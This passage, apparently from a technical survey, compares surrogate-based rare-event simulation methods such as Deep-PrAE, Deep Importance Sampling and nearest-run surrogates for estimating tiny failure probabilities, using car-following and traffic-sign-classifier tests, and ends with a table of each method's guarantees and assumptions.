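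The first experiment had two inputs and two dominating points, with failure probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. Arief and colleagues took their first-stage runs from a simple cross-entropy method that had found only one of the two points. On its own, that method gave about half the true probability, with a reported error usually below 5%. Deep-PrAE turned the same runs into valid upper and lower bounds. Using the boxes without the network produced 64 dominating points instead of two, and the upper bound was up to 100 times looser.

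Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) added two tests in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. In the first, a ten-step random walk fails if it rises above a set level, and the upper bounds were at most 2.5 times the true failure probability. In the second, a system with five inputs fails everywhere outside a ball. When the true failure probability was 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, cross-entropy methods with up to 75 normal densities underestimated it, while the Deep-PrAE bound stayed above it.

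The most realistic test simulated one car following another for 60 seconds. The leading car changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 inputs, and a run counted as a crash if the gap fell below zero. The network had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes alone. But plain Monte Carlo with 10,000 runs never produced a crash, so we don't know how loose the bound is. The following car also used a fixed formula for its acceleration rather than a learned controller.

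Monotonicity is plausible here, since harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely. Plots of outcomes for pairs of the first five inputs also looked monotone. For the car and the pedestrian, lower road friction should never prevent a collision, but faster walking may, because the pedestrian can clear the road before the car arrives. If the method assumed that faster walking is more dangerous, it would wrongly classify slower walking speeds as safe after a safe run at a high one, and the upper bound could be below P.

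The analyst can look for violations of the assumption but can't rule them out. One safe run that is at least as extreme as a failing run in every input disproves it. Random runs rarely provide such a pair. With 15 inputs, one run exceeds the other in every input in only about one of 16,000 pairs. Starting from known failures and increasing a few inputs at a time works better.

Bounds also loosen as inputs are added. At the ten-input corner, where failure requires every input to reach 1.265, ten safe runs give a bound of 5.5 times P if each falls short by 0.1 in a different input and is at 8 in the other nine. With two inputs, the same shortfall gave a bound of 1.6 times P. For general surfaces, bounds can loosen much faster. Arief and colleagues prove a bound on the network's false alarms that contains a distance, which shrinks roughly like N^(−1/n) for N first-stage runs and n inputs. Halving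 this distance takes about four times as many runs with two inputs and 33,000 times as many with 15.

### Deep Importance Sampling

Deep Importance Sampling gives up the guaranteed bound on P for a closer estimate. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues also train a ReLU network and sample around its dominating points, but they run the real system on every sample and count only real failures. They use the network only to choose where to sample, so the estimate is unbiased.

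They tested it on MicronNet, which classifies traffic signs in 32-by-32-pixel images with 98.7% accuracy. They added normal noise to each of the 1,024 pixels of correctly classified images and estimated how often the prediction became wrong. The surrogate had four layers with 72 units in total. Finding its first 100 dominating points took 72 hours, and they stopped there although many more remained.

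| | Noise with standard deviation 0.3 | Noise with standard deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate by plain Monte Carlo | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain Monte Carlo samples for a reported 10% error | 90,239 | 18,181,798 |
| Deep Importance Sampling samples | 44,204 | 418,983 |
| Deep Importance Sampling estimate divided by plain Monte Carlo | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Deep-PrAE bound divided by plain Monte Carlo | 10.0 | 14.3 |

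At the lower noise level, the method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo, or about 40 times fewer if the 40,000 labelled images used to train the surrogate are counted as samples. At the higher noise level, the method needed almost as many samples as plain Monte Carlo when those images are counted.

The estimates in the last column agree closely, but the comparison is too imprecise to confirm agreement to within 2%. At an error rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, 18.2 million samples contain only about 36 errors, so plain Monte Carlo has a relative error of about 17%. The comparison does rule out the large estimation errors that a badly placed sampling density can cause.

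The search took 72 hours, while 18 million plain runs would take about five hours at 1,000 images per second. The method therefore saves time only if each run of the real system is slow, as with a full driving simulation. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that its correctness guarantee is much weaker than that of Deep-PrAE. With only some of the dominating points, a typical estimate could be too low without any sign of it. The Deep-PrAE values were above the error rate here, but there is no obvious reason why classification errors should be monotone in pixel noise.

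An extended version, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), reports savings of more than 600-fold when errors are rarer. It also attributes the loose Deep-PrAE bound to first-stage runs that explore too little of the failure surface, a problem that grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Its iterative version fits a preliminary network, collects new runs around that network's dominating points, and repeats, which made the bound considerably tighter.

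### Failures that no run has entered

A surrogate can predict a separate failure region only if a run has landed in it or the assumed shape of the failure set implies it. Vořechovský demonstrates this with a function that has 20 small closed failure regions around the origin and one large region farther out. In the trial he describes, the method found fewer than half of the small regions. The surrogate classified the others as safe because the runs around them were safe, so the method was unlikely to sample there again. It typically estimated the failure probability at 0.034, while the true value is 0.073. About 1,300 plain Monte Carlo runs would have estimated it with an error of 10%.

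The usual stopping rule doesn't detect this. Vořechovský suggests stopping when ψ falls below about a hundredth of the estimated P, but warns that the method may not have found all the important regions by then. ψ measures only how much space lies around a candidate, not whether that space is safe.

Plain Monte Carlo runs can put an upper bound on the probability of failures that the surrogate missed, just as they can for regions that importance sampling missed. For P = 10⁻⁵, it takes 3 million runs to show that these failures add less than 10% to P, far more than the surrogate needed.

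### More inputs and more corners

Adding inputs makes exploration sparser. To explore down to a probability of 10⁻⁶, Vořechovský's rule uses 102 candidates with two inputs and 621 with ten, but the surface they have to cover grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a half-space with ten inputs and P = 10⁻⁶, the method needed about 500 runs to find its first failure. Given the values of g = β − u₁, an HL–RF search would find the design point in about a dozen runs.

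The ten-input corner is even harder because failure requires all ten inputs to be positive. At most one in 1,024 points on any sphere can fail, so the 621 candidates would probably all be safe.

Refining the boundary then takes even more runs. The important part of a flat failure surface is about four units wide in every direction along it. Spacing the runs one unit apart would take 4 runs with two inputs and 4⁹, or about 260,000, with ten. Vořechovský considers problems with tens or hundreds of inputs an open challenge for this approach. A surrogate that assumes a simpler shape, such as a flat boundary, needs far fewer runs, but it can be badly wrong if the real surface bends.

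ReLU surrogates also introduce kinks that the real system may not have. In the five-input test of Arief and colleagues, the real failure surface is a smooth sphere, but networks with 10, 15 and 20 hidden units had 49, 80 and 153 dominating points. The larger networks gave tighter bounds by using more flat pieces, which meet at corners. A FORM analysis of such a network would find one point on one piece, so its result would reflect the network's geometry more than the system's.

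FORM is rarely worth running on a surrogate. It reduces the number of runs needed, which helps when each run is slow, but a small network can evaluate a hundred million inputs in minutes on ordinary hardware. That is enough for plain Monte Carlo to estimate a predicted failure probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%, without assuming anything about corners or separate regions. For rarer failures, the analyst can sample the surrogate in a ring or around its dominating points.

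### What each method guarantees

| Method | Result | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Estimate of P | None | Runs have reached every important region, and the chosen K suits the surface |
| Probabilistic support vector machine | Higher estimate of P | At least the ordinary SVM estimate, but possibly below P | The same, and realistic error probabilities near the boundary |
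| Nearest-run surrogate (Vořechovský) | Estimate of P | None | Few inputs, and failure regions that widen away from the origin |
| Mesh (Gerasimov and Vořechovský) | Failed, safe, mixed and unexplored probabilities | A lower bound if the failure set is convex, an upper bound if the safe set is | No more than about eight inputs, and no small enclosed regions |
| Bayesian safety validation | Estimate of P and the most likely failure found | None that holds for every failure set | The Gaussian process describes how outcomes vary between runs |
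| Deep-PrAE (Arief and colleagues) | Upper and lower bounds on P | Holds with a chosen confidence | The failure set is monotone |
| Deep Importance Sampling (Arief and colleagues) | Estimate of P | Correct on average, but a typical estimate may be too low | The sampling centres cover every important region |
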